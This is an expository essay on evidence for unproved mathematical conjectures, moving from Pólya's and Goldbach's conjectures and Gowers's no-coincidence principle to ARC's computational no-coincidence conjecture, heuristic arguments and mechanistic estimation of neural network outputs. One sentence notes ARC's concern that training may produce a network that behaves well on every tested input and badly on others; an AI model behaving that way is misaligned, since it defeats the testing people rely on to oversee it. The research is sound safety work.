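One of Pólya's own conjectures shows how badly checking cases can mislead. Pólya found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). In 1919 he published the conjecture that this holds for every n from 2 onwards. *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (Baker, 2024) describes the disproof. C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958 without finding a counterexample. R. S. Lehman found one two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is n = 906,150,257, so the conjecture holds for more than 900 million cases in a row before it fails.

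There had been reasons to doubt the conjecture. It implies that certain numbers connected with the Riemann zeta function are related in a way that mathematicians consider unlikely. Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed that there are no such relations when they explained Chebyshev's bias. Also, in the table up to 1,500, exactly half of the numbers up to n = 586 have an odd number of prime factors, and one more number with an even number of them would have refuted the conjecture.

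In 2007 Baker argued that checked cases give no support to a conjecture about all numbers. Every number we can check is small compared with almost all the others, and we know that a number's size can affect how likely it is to have a given property. For example, primes and squares become rarer as numbers get larger. Our sample is therefore biased, however many cases we check.

Baker now rejects this conclusion. He still thinks the sample is biased, but he argues that the bias makes the evidence stronger. If we want to test a supposed limit on human strength, a thousand professional athletes are a better sample than a thousand people chosen at random, because an athlete is more likely to exceed the limit. Similarly, small numbers combine important properties in unusual ways, so a false conjecture is likely to fail among them. For example, 2 is both even and prime, and Goldbach's conjecture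 has to exclude it. The only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144.

Baker allows that small numbers aren't an especially severe test of some conjectures. One example is the claim that no number is a sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. Larger numbers have more cubes below them and so more chances to be a counterexample. Baker doesn't count Pólya's conjecture as an exception, and says that Pólya had real evidence for it and was simply unlucky. But the conjecture is about running totals, and even a very unusual small number changes a total by only one, so small numbers don't seem to test this conjecture especially severely either. We have to know something about a conjecture before we can say whether small numbers test it severely.

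Counting successful cases is not enough without this kind of knowledge, as a simple model shows. Suppose that we draw balls from a bag, putting each one back, and that at first we consider every proportion of white balls equally likely. After m white balls and no others, the probability that the next n are all white is

(m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

When n equals m, this probability is about 1/2 no matter how many balls we have drawn, and it approaches 0 as n grows. So if the cases of a conjecture were like balls from this bag, our credence that the conjecture always holds would stay at zero no matter how many successes we saw.

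We usually know more than the number of successes. Goldbach's conjecture, which may be an accident even if it is true, holds for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Better evidence comes from the partition function, which counts the ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes. There are 6 ways for 100, 127 for 10,000 and 5,402 for a million. A rough estimate that treats the primes as randomly scattered gives more than a million billion ways for numbers near 4 × 10¹⁸. The count varies from one even number to the next, but for the conjecture to fail, it would have to drop from roughly this size to zero. So Goldbach's conjecture gets further from failing as the numbers grow, whereas the two counts that Pólya's conjecture compares were still equal at 586.

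An analogy can also be stronger evidence than checked cases. When Corfield wrote, mathematicians had verified the Riemann hypothesis for the first 1.5 billion zeros. But Christopher Deninger, a number theorist he quotes, thought the best reason to believe it was an analogy with certain curves, for which André Weil had proved the corresponding statement.

A few dozen random checks can give strong evidence that a large number n is prime. By a theorem, if n is not prime, at least half of the numbers below it are witnesses, meaning that an easy calculation with any one of them shows that n has factors. If n were not prime, the chance of picking 50 numbers at random without finding a witness would be less than one in a million billion. The sample is unbiased because we choose at random from all the numbers below n. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose work Corfield discusses, found no difference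 between this kind of evidence and proof as grounds for belief. They still differ in what they explain, since the test doesn't show why n has no factors.

Mathematicians need evidence of this sort to decide what to work on. James Franklin, whom Baker quotes, points out that anyone can produce conjectures, and that choosing between them only makes sense if the evidence supports some better than others. In *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, Paseau (2023) argues that justification without proof is pervasive in mathematics and respectable. The examples support this, as long as "evidence" means more than a count of the cases where a conjecture held.

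### Credence in theorems

The standard rules of probability don't allow a mathematician to have a credence of, say, 0.4 in a statement that turns out to be a theorem, although we have been assuming that this is possible. They give every logical truth a credence of 1, and they require a conclusion to have at least as much credence as the premises that imply it. Anyone who was certain of the axioms would therefore have had to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pólya's pattern for verified consequences would also be useless in mathematics, because B is usually a theorem or the result of a calculation. P(B) would then already be 1, so learning B couldn't raise P(A).

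Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Corfield argues that any probabilistic account of mathematical reasoning has to drop the assumption behind it. He discusses several ways to do so:

- Bruno de Finetti treats probability as a measure of a person's uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a digit of π.
- Ian Hacking restricts the rules to what a person actually knows. Someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together.
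- Jaynes requires equal credence in two equivalent statements, but in some passages only once someone has established that they are equivalent.

Halpern's impossible worlds, which he uses in his theory of mathematical explanation, deal with a similar problem.

A common objection is that people who break the standard rules will lose money. For example, someone who thinks 91 is probably prime will lose a bet to anyone who knows that 7 × 13 is 91. Corfield replies that losing to a better-informed person isn't irrational, in mathematics or anywhere else. Betting without doing an easy calculation may still be foolish, but it is just as foolish to bet on the color of your socks without looking down.

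The formula P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B) still holds under these changes for anyone who knows that A implies B and isn't yet certain of B, which was Euler's position before each of his checks. But the weaker rules let people start with almost any credences. Most people would give a credence of 1/10 to the claim that a particular digit of π that nobody has calculated is a 9. Corfield notes that Hacking's rules don't require this figure. It seems to come from having no reason to expect one digit more than another.

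## Must a very improbable mathematical fact have a reason?

If we have no reason to expect one digit of π more than another, we may also be able to conclude something about all the digits together. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. In the long run, each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, but they are a long way from proving it. No one has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

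Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, defends the belief in two steps:

1. If π is not normal, there has to be a reason for the bias in its digits.
2. Almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits, and there is no sign of one.

The first step applies his no-coincidence principle, which is that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. The reason must be an argument but need not be a rigorous proof.

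To see why a bias would be outrageous, suppose 11% of the digits of π were 7s. The first hundred digits would then include eleven 7s instead of ten, which is not unusual. But the first million would include 110,000 instead of 100,000. A random sequence of that length usually comes within a few hundred of 100,000, so this would be about 33 standard deviations too many. The chance of a random sequence having so high a proportion of 7s shrinks towards zero as the number of digits grows.

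Gowers considers the second step slightly less convincing, because some patterns last a surprisingly long time and then stop. For example,

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would see only 9s and might well conclude that this is a whole number. It isn't, but there is a reason why it comes so close. The number equals a series whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny. The largest of these is −196,884/e^(π√163), or about −0.00000000000075. (This is the same 196,884 that McKay noticed in the j-function.)

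A bias in the digits of π would have to do the opposite and begin only after many digits. When Gowers wrote, people had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding any pattern, and he found it very hard to imagine a proof that some bias began after that.

On this view, to say that π is probably normal is to say that reasons for this kind of bias are rare, and we judge how rare they are from similar cases. Which cases count as similar depends on what we know. For example, (1 + √2)³⁰ is very close to a whole number, because (1 + √2)³⁰ + (1 − √2)³⁰ is a whole number (the terms containing √2 cancel) and (1 − √2)³⁰ is only about 0.000000000003. Someone who doesn't know this trick might think that (1 + √2)³⁰ is no more likely than any other number to be close to a whole number, but anyone who knows it will expect powers of this kind to be.

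Gowers does not justify the principle, and says he finds it rather mysterious. He relies on long experience of coincidences that turned out to have reasons. But this experience may be a biased sample. If π had only finitely many 7s for no reason, presumably nobody could prove it, so it would never count as a counterexample. Coincidences we can confirm by calculation are a fairer test, because we can discover them whether or not they have a reason.

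### True "just because"

In *Opinion 90*, the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger (2008) compares mathematicians who believe that "every coincidence must have a reason" with religious believers. He grants that their faith has led to a lot of deep mathematics, but suspects that many elegant results are true "Just Because".

Several of Zeilberger's examples are not very improbable, so Gowers could agree that they have no reason. One is the repeated 1828 in e. Four given digits have a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating the four before them, and we might have noticed such a repeat at many places in many famous numbers. Another is that 25 is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either five who all love each other or four who all hate each other, but some number had to be the smallest. Zeilberger also mentions the four-color theorem, but mathematicians had known since the nineteenth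 century that five colors are always enough and that some maps need four, so the answer had to be four or five.

His best example concerns walks on a grid. A walk starts in the corner of a quarter of the plane and never leaves that quarter. Each step goes one place left, right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the left. There are 2 such walks that return to the corner after two steps, 11 after four, 85 after six and 782 after eight. Ira Gessel conjectured a simple formula for these numbers. It amounts to saying that we can get from the number for 2n steps to the next one by multiplying by

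4(6n + 5)(2n + 1)/((3n + 5)(n + 2)).

When n is 1 this is 5.5, and 2 × 5.5 = 11. The rule would be very unlikely to work for every n by coincidence, since most similar kinds of walk have very complicated counts. Zeilberger, Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan proved the conjecture using a fast computer. Zeilberger called the proof ugly and offered $100 for a short one that needs no computer, hoping that nobody would ever win. Alin Bostan, Irina Kurkova and Kilian Raschel later found a proof by hand using the theory of elliptic functions. This weakens the example, though a proof by hand doesn't necessarily explain its theorem.

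The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reason, which Gowers doesn't define. If every proof is a reason, then the computer proof of Gessel's formula is a reason for it. If a reason has to treat all the cases together, as Baker and Lange require of anything that rules out coincidence, then a very improbable theorem could have a proof but no reason.

Gregory Chaitin has argued that infinitely many mathematical facts are true for no reason, and his examples don't depend on which proofs anyone prefers. His number Ω is the probability that a computer program eventually stops if we choose each of its bits by tossing a coin. Every binary digit of Ω has a definite value, but Chaitin proved that a theory whose axioms can be written in N bits can determine at most N + c digits, where c is a fixed number. To prove more digits, we have to add about as much information to the axioms as the new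 digits contain. He concludes that the digits have their values for no reason simpler than the digits themselves.

This is compatible with Gowers's principle because each digit of Ω had to be 0 or 1, and neither would have been a surprising coincidence. A long-run excess of 1s would be an outrageous coincidence, but mathematicians have proved that Ω is normal, which rules it out. So Chaitin's result gives us many facts without reasons, but not improbable ones.

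### How many coincidences could we have noticed?

Richard Guy, who asked about the two equations with the same solutions, also proposed a "strong law of small numbers". The law is that there aren't enough small numbers for all the things we want them to do, so they often produce patterns by accident. A standard example is the list

31, 331, 3331, 33331, 333331, 3333331, 33333331.

All seven numbers are prime, but the next, 333,333,331, is 17 × 19,607,843. None of the numbers in the list is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If primes were scattered at random among such numbers, the six after 31 would all be prime about one time in 600. No number of this form is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 either, which raises the chance to about one in 80. We could make dozens of similar lists by repeating one digit and changing the first or last, so it isn't very surprising that one of them starts with seven primes.

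Suppose we could have tested N statements that are about equally simple, each with a chance p of being true by luck. We should expect about N × p of them to be true. Finding a true one is at most a modest coincidence if this number is close to 1 or larger, and an outrageous one if it is far below 1. A statement that takes 20 bits to write down is one of about a million of that length, so its truth would be an outrageous coincidence only if its chance of being true by luck were far below one in a million.

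Gowers applies a less formal version of this test to π, which has six 9s in a row within its first 800 decimal places. He finds this surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. The chance that some digit appears six times in a row that early is a little under 1%. We would also have noticed 123456, or the same thing in e or √2, so some such pattern was quite likely to turn up.

The same test distinguishes two close agreements that look equally impressive. We should expect Press's program to find matches as close as the one with π, because its hundred million expressions make about 5 million billion pairs. But the chance that a random number is as close to a whole number as e^(π√163) is about one in 670 billion, and we would reach this number within the first few hundred tries if we put 1, 2, 3 and so on under the square root. We should therefore expect its closeness to a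 whole number to have a reason, and it does.

The difficulty is deciding which statements are about equally simple. Gowers suggests that a description is more natural if it relies less on arbitrary constants, but he admits that he cannot precisely define a miracle or a nice formula. If we decide what else would have counted only after finding a pattern, we can make the pattern look more or less surprising.

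### A version for circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing one property in advance and asking which objects have it. The objects are circuits, which turn one string of bits into another by passing it through a series of simple gates. In a reversible circuit, no gate gives the same output for two different inputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings.

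A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

P is extremely unlikely to hold by luck. Let n be 4, so that the strings have 12 bits. If the last four are zeros, the other eight can be anything, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 inputs to consider. A random output ends in four zeros with a chance of 1/16, so we would expect about 16 of the 256 outputs to do so. Treating the outputs as independent, the chance that none does is

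(15/16)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.00000007,

or about 7 in 100 million. (In a perfectly random shuffle no two outputs are the same, which lowers the chance to about 4 in 100 million.)

For any n, there are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2^(2n)).

For large m, (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e. Here m is 2ⁿ, and the exponent is 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ, so the chance is about (1/e)^(2ⁿ), or e^(−2ⁿ). The chance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴ when n is 10.

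Whether we should expect any circuit to have P also depends on how many circuits there are. In ARC's random circuits, the bits pass through n² layers. Each layer divides them at random into groups of three and sends each group through one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates. If these circuits behaved like random shuffles, a huge number would have P by chance when n = 4, because there are so many circuits. But when n = 17, there are fewer than 10^(42,000) circuits, and each would have less than a 1 in 10^(56,000) chance of having P, so we would not expect even one to have it.

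Some circuits of every size have P because they don't behave like random shuffles. For example, if a circuit changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. ARC expects every large circuit with P to have some structure that explains why it has P, although the structure is usually less obvious.

The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that can recognize this structure if someone points it out. V receives a circuit and an advice string, which is a sequence of bits that may contain a hint. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the circuit. V has to meet two conditions:

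1. For every circuit with P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

V may accept some circuits that don't have P, so its acceptance is not a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. This leaves only 2ⁿ cases to consider, because the first n bits don't affect whether the output ends in n zeros. The chance that none of these cases gives such an output is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind have P and others don't, and V may be unable to tell them apart. V can accept them all, because the advice "the first n bits never change" makes P quite likely and hardly any random circuits have this feature.

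### Why not a simpler property?

ARC first considered circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property of outputting 1 for every input. This choice failed for two reasons. The first is that random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions. With enough layers, most of them give the same output for every input, so it isn't surprising when one always outputs 1.

The other problem is that V wouldn't need any advice. It could try seven random inputs and accept if they all gave 1. It would then accept every circuit with the property, but a random function less than 1% of the time, since 1/2⁷ is 1/128. V would meet both conditions without any information about why a circuit always gives 1.

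ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. A random function would output all zeros on about 2ⁿ inputs, but these are only one in every 2ⁿ inputs, so when n is 50 a random sample would almost certainly miss them. This prevents V from succeeding by sampling, but most random circuits with many layers still ignore their inputs. Reversible circuits can't, because different inputs always give different outputs. As far as ARC knows, using reversible circuits solves the problem, though it would revise the conjecture if someone found another trick.

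### A weaker relative of NP = coNP

A single input that ends in n zeros and gives an output ending in n zeros is enough to show that a circuit doesn't have P. Showing that a circuit does have P seems much harder, since there are 2^(2n) inputs to rule out. A question is in NP if a "yes" always has a short proof that we can check quickly, and in coNP if a "no" always does, so the question of whether a circuit has P is in coNP. Nobody knows whether every question in coNP is also in NP, but most experts think the answer is no.

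P is as hard as anything in coNP. To see this, take any circuit B that has n bits of input and one bit of output. B is satisfiable if at least one input makes it give 1. Now build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

- If B(x) = 1, it leaves all three blocks unchanged.
- If B(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z.

Applying this circuit twice restores the original input, so it is reversible. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when B is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest problems in coNP, so deciding whether a reversible circuit has P is just as hard.

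If V had to reject every circuit without P, rather than 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Allowing some mistakes makes V's task much easier. For example, V could accept any circuit that used one type of gate unusually often, without checking whether it had P, because few random circuits use gates so unevenly. So someone can reasonably believe both the conjecture and that NP ≠ coNP.

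ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which means that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has P by luck, and ARC doubts that this is possible, however unlikely such a circuit is. But someone could still find a particular V and have good evidence that it works, as we do for Goldbach's conjecture.

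Disproving the conjecture would be difficult too, because it would solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. De Bona points out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) that if the conjecture is false, then NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. (Here P is the class of problems that we can solve quickly, not the property of circuits.)

### Replacing the 99%

De Bona's main result is about the figure of 99%, which looks arbitrary. He shows that, under an extra assumption, V could turn away any share of the circuits without P short of all of them. The idea is to use V twice:

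1. Call a circuit a false positive if some advice makes V accept it but it doesn't have P. We can show that a circuit is a false positive by giving the advice and an input that violates P, so this question is in NP.
2. Not having P is as hard as anything in NP. There is therefore a quick way to translate any circuit C into another circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.
3. The new verifier accepts C only if it receives advice that makes V accept both C and f(C).
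4. If C has P, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) has P too and suitable advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and there may be no advice that makes V accept it.

The extra assumption, which de Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that we can always choose a translation that removes at least some fixed fraction of the false positives. If each round removes half, 14 rounds reduce them from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in a million. But each round makes the verifier slower, and de Bona's upper bound on its running time grows very quickly as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks.

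He thinks the stronger version should make us less confident in the original conjecture, which he is inclined to believe is false. Two ARC researchers replied to his post. One found the stronger version plausible, given how slow the verifier may become, but saw no particular reason to accept the extra assumption. The other discussed a variant in which the running time grows much more slowly. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so this variant would give a verifier that never makes mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. He doubted that anyone could show this easily. The result therefore seems to test Reduction-Regularity more than it counts against the conjecture.

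### Random neural networks

ARC's interest in circuits comes from its work on neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one would, and ARC thinks this very surprising fact ought to have an explanation. Reversible circuits are a simple place to test that idea. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose using neural networks with random weights instead.

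Dunbar and Aaronson first had to find random networks that behave like random functions. A network applies an activation function to each number as it passes from one layer to the next. With ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with 0, the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike as the network gets deeper, much as they do in ARC's first kind of circuit. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in very wide networks, under certain approximations, the correlation between outputs shrinks to zero if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of 0 over normally distributed inputs.

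If the activation function squares each number, for example, a correlation of c in one layer becomes (1 + 2c²)/3 in the next. Starting from 0.9, the correlation falls towards 1/2 rather than 0. If the function squares each number and then subtracts 1, its average output is 0 and c becomes c². The correlation then goes from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Dunbar and Aaronson use tanh, a more common function whose average output is also 0.

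Their version of the conjecture is about random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. The conditions on V are the same as before.

However, this property doesn't seem to be rare. The chance that all n numbers in an output are negative is 1/2ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one input will give such an output. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property. V would have to accept all of these, so it couldn't reject 99% of random networks. We could fix this by looking at only half of the numbers in each output, because the chance that no input makes all of those negative is about e^(−2^(n/2)), which is tiny for large n.

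Dunbar and Aaronson mention as another limitation that the outputs of random reversible circuits are much closer to independent than they can show for networks of a reasonable size, and that matching the circuits might require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

They suggest that if ARC's conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That doesn't follow, because the conjecture requires V to recognize every circuit with P. A given V would fail this requirement if it missed just one such circuit at each of infinitely many sizes, even if it handled all the others perfectly.

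### Advice that isn't a reason

The conjecture could also be true without showing that improbable facts have reasons. V only has to accept the right circuits, and ARC acknowledges that the advice might not contain any information about a circuit's structure. For example, the verifier that tries seven inputs distinguishes circuits that always give 1 from random functions without using any reason. Someone may find a similar trick for reversible circuits. ARC thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

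The conjecture requires only that a suitable advice string exists, not that anyone can find it. Suppose someone builds a circuit with P and then disguises it so well that nobody else can tell how it works. A description of how they built it might still be good advice.

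## What would explain a network's behavior without proving it?

Let a, b and c be three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let X = a AND b and Y = a AND c. An AND is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so X and Y are each 1 a quarter of the time. If we presume that X and Y are independent, they should both be 1 in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases. But listing all eight possible inputs proves that the answer is 1/8, because X and Y are both 1 only when a, b and c are all 1.

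The estimate was too low because X and Y share the input a. Once we know this, we can correct the estimate without listing anything. When a is 0, X and Y are both 0. When a is 1, X is the same as b and Y is the same as c, so they are both 1 with probability 1/4. Since a is 1 with probability 1/2, the probability that X and Y are both 1 is 1/8.

Both calculations are heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from its structure using default assumptions that we may have to revise. The default here is the presumption of independence, under which we treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The second calculation still relies on this presumption for b and c. If they were the outputs of other gates that shared an input, we would have to revise the estimate again. Heuristic arguments are therefore defeasible, like Pólya's plausible reasoning.

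Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether one general method lies behind arguments like these. They don't claim that the presumption is new. Tao had already stated it in much the same form, and the estimate for Goldbach's conjecture that treats the primes as randomly scattered depends on it. They want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts the intuitively valid uses of the presumption without accepting spurious arguments. They suggest conditions that a good estimator should meet and describe a simple candidate that turns out to be inadequate.

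### From one layer to the next

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which each layer takes weighted sums of all the numbers in the previous layer and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each sum. If the inputs are random, every number inside the network has a probability distribution. A heuristic argument can pass a summary of these distributions from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

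The simplest summary is a list of means, and a better one also includes covariances. The covariance of X and Y is the mean of XY minus the product of their means. In the circuit it is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, which equals the error we made by presuming independence.

Covariances matter in a network for the same reason. Suppose u and v are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next layer computes ReLU(u + v). The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 has a mean of about 0.4 times the variable's standard deviation. If u and v are independent, their sum has variance 2 and the mean output is 0.56. If their covariance is 1/2, the sum has variance 3 and the mean output is 0.69. If v is always −u, the output is always 0.

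Even a full list of covariances can miss a dependence among three variables. Let s and t each be 1 or −1 at random, and let r be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so their covariances are all 0. If we presumed that all three were independent, we would expect them all to equal 1 an eighth of the time. This happens a quarter of the time, because r is 1 whenever s and t both are.

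Cumulants extend the list to include relationships like this. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances account for, and for s, t and r it is 1. Higher orders continue in the same way. For normally distributed quantities, every cumulant from the third order up is 0, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

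### Counting surprise in bits

We could keep adding corrections like these until an estimate matched any fact we liked, so we need a way to penalize them. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring everything in bits of surprise, where an event with probability 1/2ᵏ has k bits. The total surprise of a fact is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

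Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network does something that had about a one in a million chance of happening by luck, which is 20 bits of surprise. Someone explains it by pointing out eight features of the network, each of which had an even chance of being otherwise. Given those features, the behavior had a 1/4 chance. Describing the features takes 8 bits and 2 bits of surprise remain, so the total falls from 20 to 10. If the explanation had needed 25 such features, describing them would have taken more than the original 20 bits, and we would have done better to call the behavior a fluke.

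ARC's own example is a circuit with eight input bits. The bits feed two trees, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOTs, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit gives TRUE for all 256 inputs. ARC compares four explanations, each of which adds something to the one before:

| What the explanation points out | Cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
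| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOTs in the two trees follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one tree is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs seems as likely to be FALSE as TRUE. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR makes each TRUE less surprising. The pattern of NOTs makes the two trees disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the expected share of TRUEs from 75% to about 78%. The last pattern shows that one tree is the exact negation of the other, because "not (p and q)" means the same as "not p, or not q". A statement or its negation is always true, so the TRUEs are no longer surprising at all.

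The final explanation is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. The method also allows explanations that go case by case. If a network has memorized a list of facts, that list may be the best explanation of its answers, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

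The table also shows that the total is a poor way to tell whether an unfinished explanation is on the right track, though it is a good way to compare finished ones. The third explanation contains 15 of the 22 bits that separate the second from the complete one, yet it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. If someone had noticed the swapped gates before the pattern of NOTs, the total would presumably have risen to about 114, since the swap doesn't help until the NOTs match too. This could be a problem for ARC, which hopes to explain networks by adjusting candidate explanations in small steps to lower the total. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objects more generally that being able to score an explanation doesn't show how to find one.

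### Never assume that the unseen is like the seen

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. This works for any network, but it doesn't explain why the average is what it is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that are mechanistic, though it has no exact definition of the word. Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that behavior we haven't seen is like behavior we have seen. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, we may not assume that they are correlated on others.

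The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and we then run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when n is 20, because it averages the 100 observed outputs with 0 for every other input.

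The rule forbids the estimator from answering 1 without an explanation, even after a hundred 1s in a row. This looks perverse, since anyone who saw those 1s would expect another. ARC agrees that the 1s show there is a reason. It believes that if the network always gives 1, a short explanation of this exists, and an estimator that receives the explanation can answer 1. ARC is concerned that training may produce a network that behaves well on every input anyone tries and badly on some others.

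The rule looks better when applied to Pólya's question about prime factors. Give each number a score of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and 520 of them score 1. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. If we instead presume that the scores average 0 and are unrelated to one another, the mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. At 906,150,257, where Pólya's conjecture first fails, numbers with an even number of prime factors outnumber the rest by one, so the true average there is about a billionth. The rule allows picking numbers at random, as long as we don't treat them as representative of the others.

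ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least about as well as sampling, if they come with a good enough explanation. If we average 1/ε² random runs of a network, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 runs, for example, the estimate is typically off by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation not much longer than the list of weights, such that for any ε the estimator

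1. takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or less,
2. has a squared error no larger than sampling's, and
3. is mechanistic.

This has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average output. ARC therefore divides the input into two parts, c and x, and asks for the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. The same explanation has to work for every value of c, and there are generally too many values for it to list all the answers.

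ARC argues for the principle using a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the difference is far too large to be luck, so by the no-coincidence principle some structure must be behind it. Different gates might share inputs, as X and Y did, and the explanation can then include this fact. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then identifies the ten bits, and the estimator runs the 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts half of the others as 1s. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random runs would give, which is better but not dramatically so. This is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.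 ARC expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a version called "train and explain". A second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, in about the same amount of time as the training takes. The explanation only has to be usable by the estimator, so it might be as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand.

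### Random networks

The principle's main success so far concerns MLPs with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take the weights of one particular network and estimate its mean output over normally distributed inputs. They choose a number K and track cumulants up to order K:

1. The inputs are independent with variance 1, so all their other cumulants are 0.
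2. At each set of weights, the cumulants of the weighted sums follow directly from those of the layer before.
3. At each activation function, the algorithm approximates the function by polynomials suited to a normal distribution, and uses them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

In a layer of n numbers, the covariance of two different numbers is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a number's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as n grows. In the third step, the algorithm therefore treats terms more exactly when they repeat a number. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a smaller one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

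With both refinements, the mean squared error falls like 1/nᴷ, so when K is 3, doubling the width makes the error about eight times smaller. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². Their algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants that get worse with more layers. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n².

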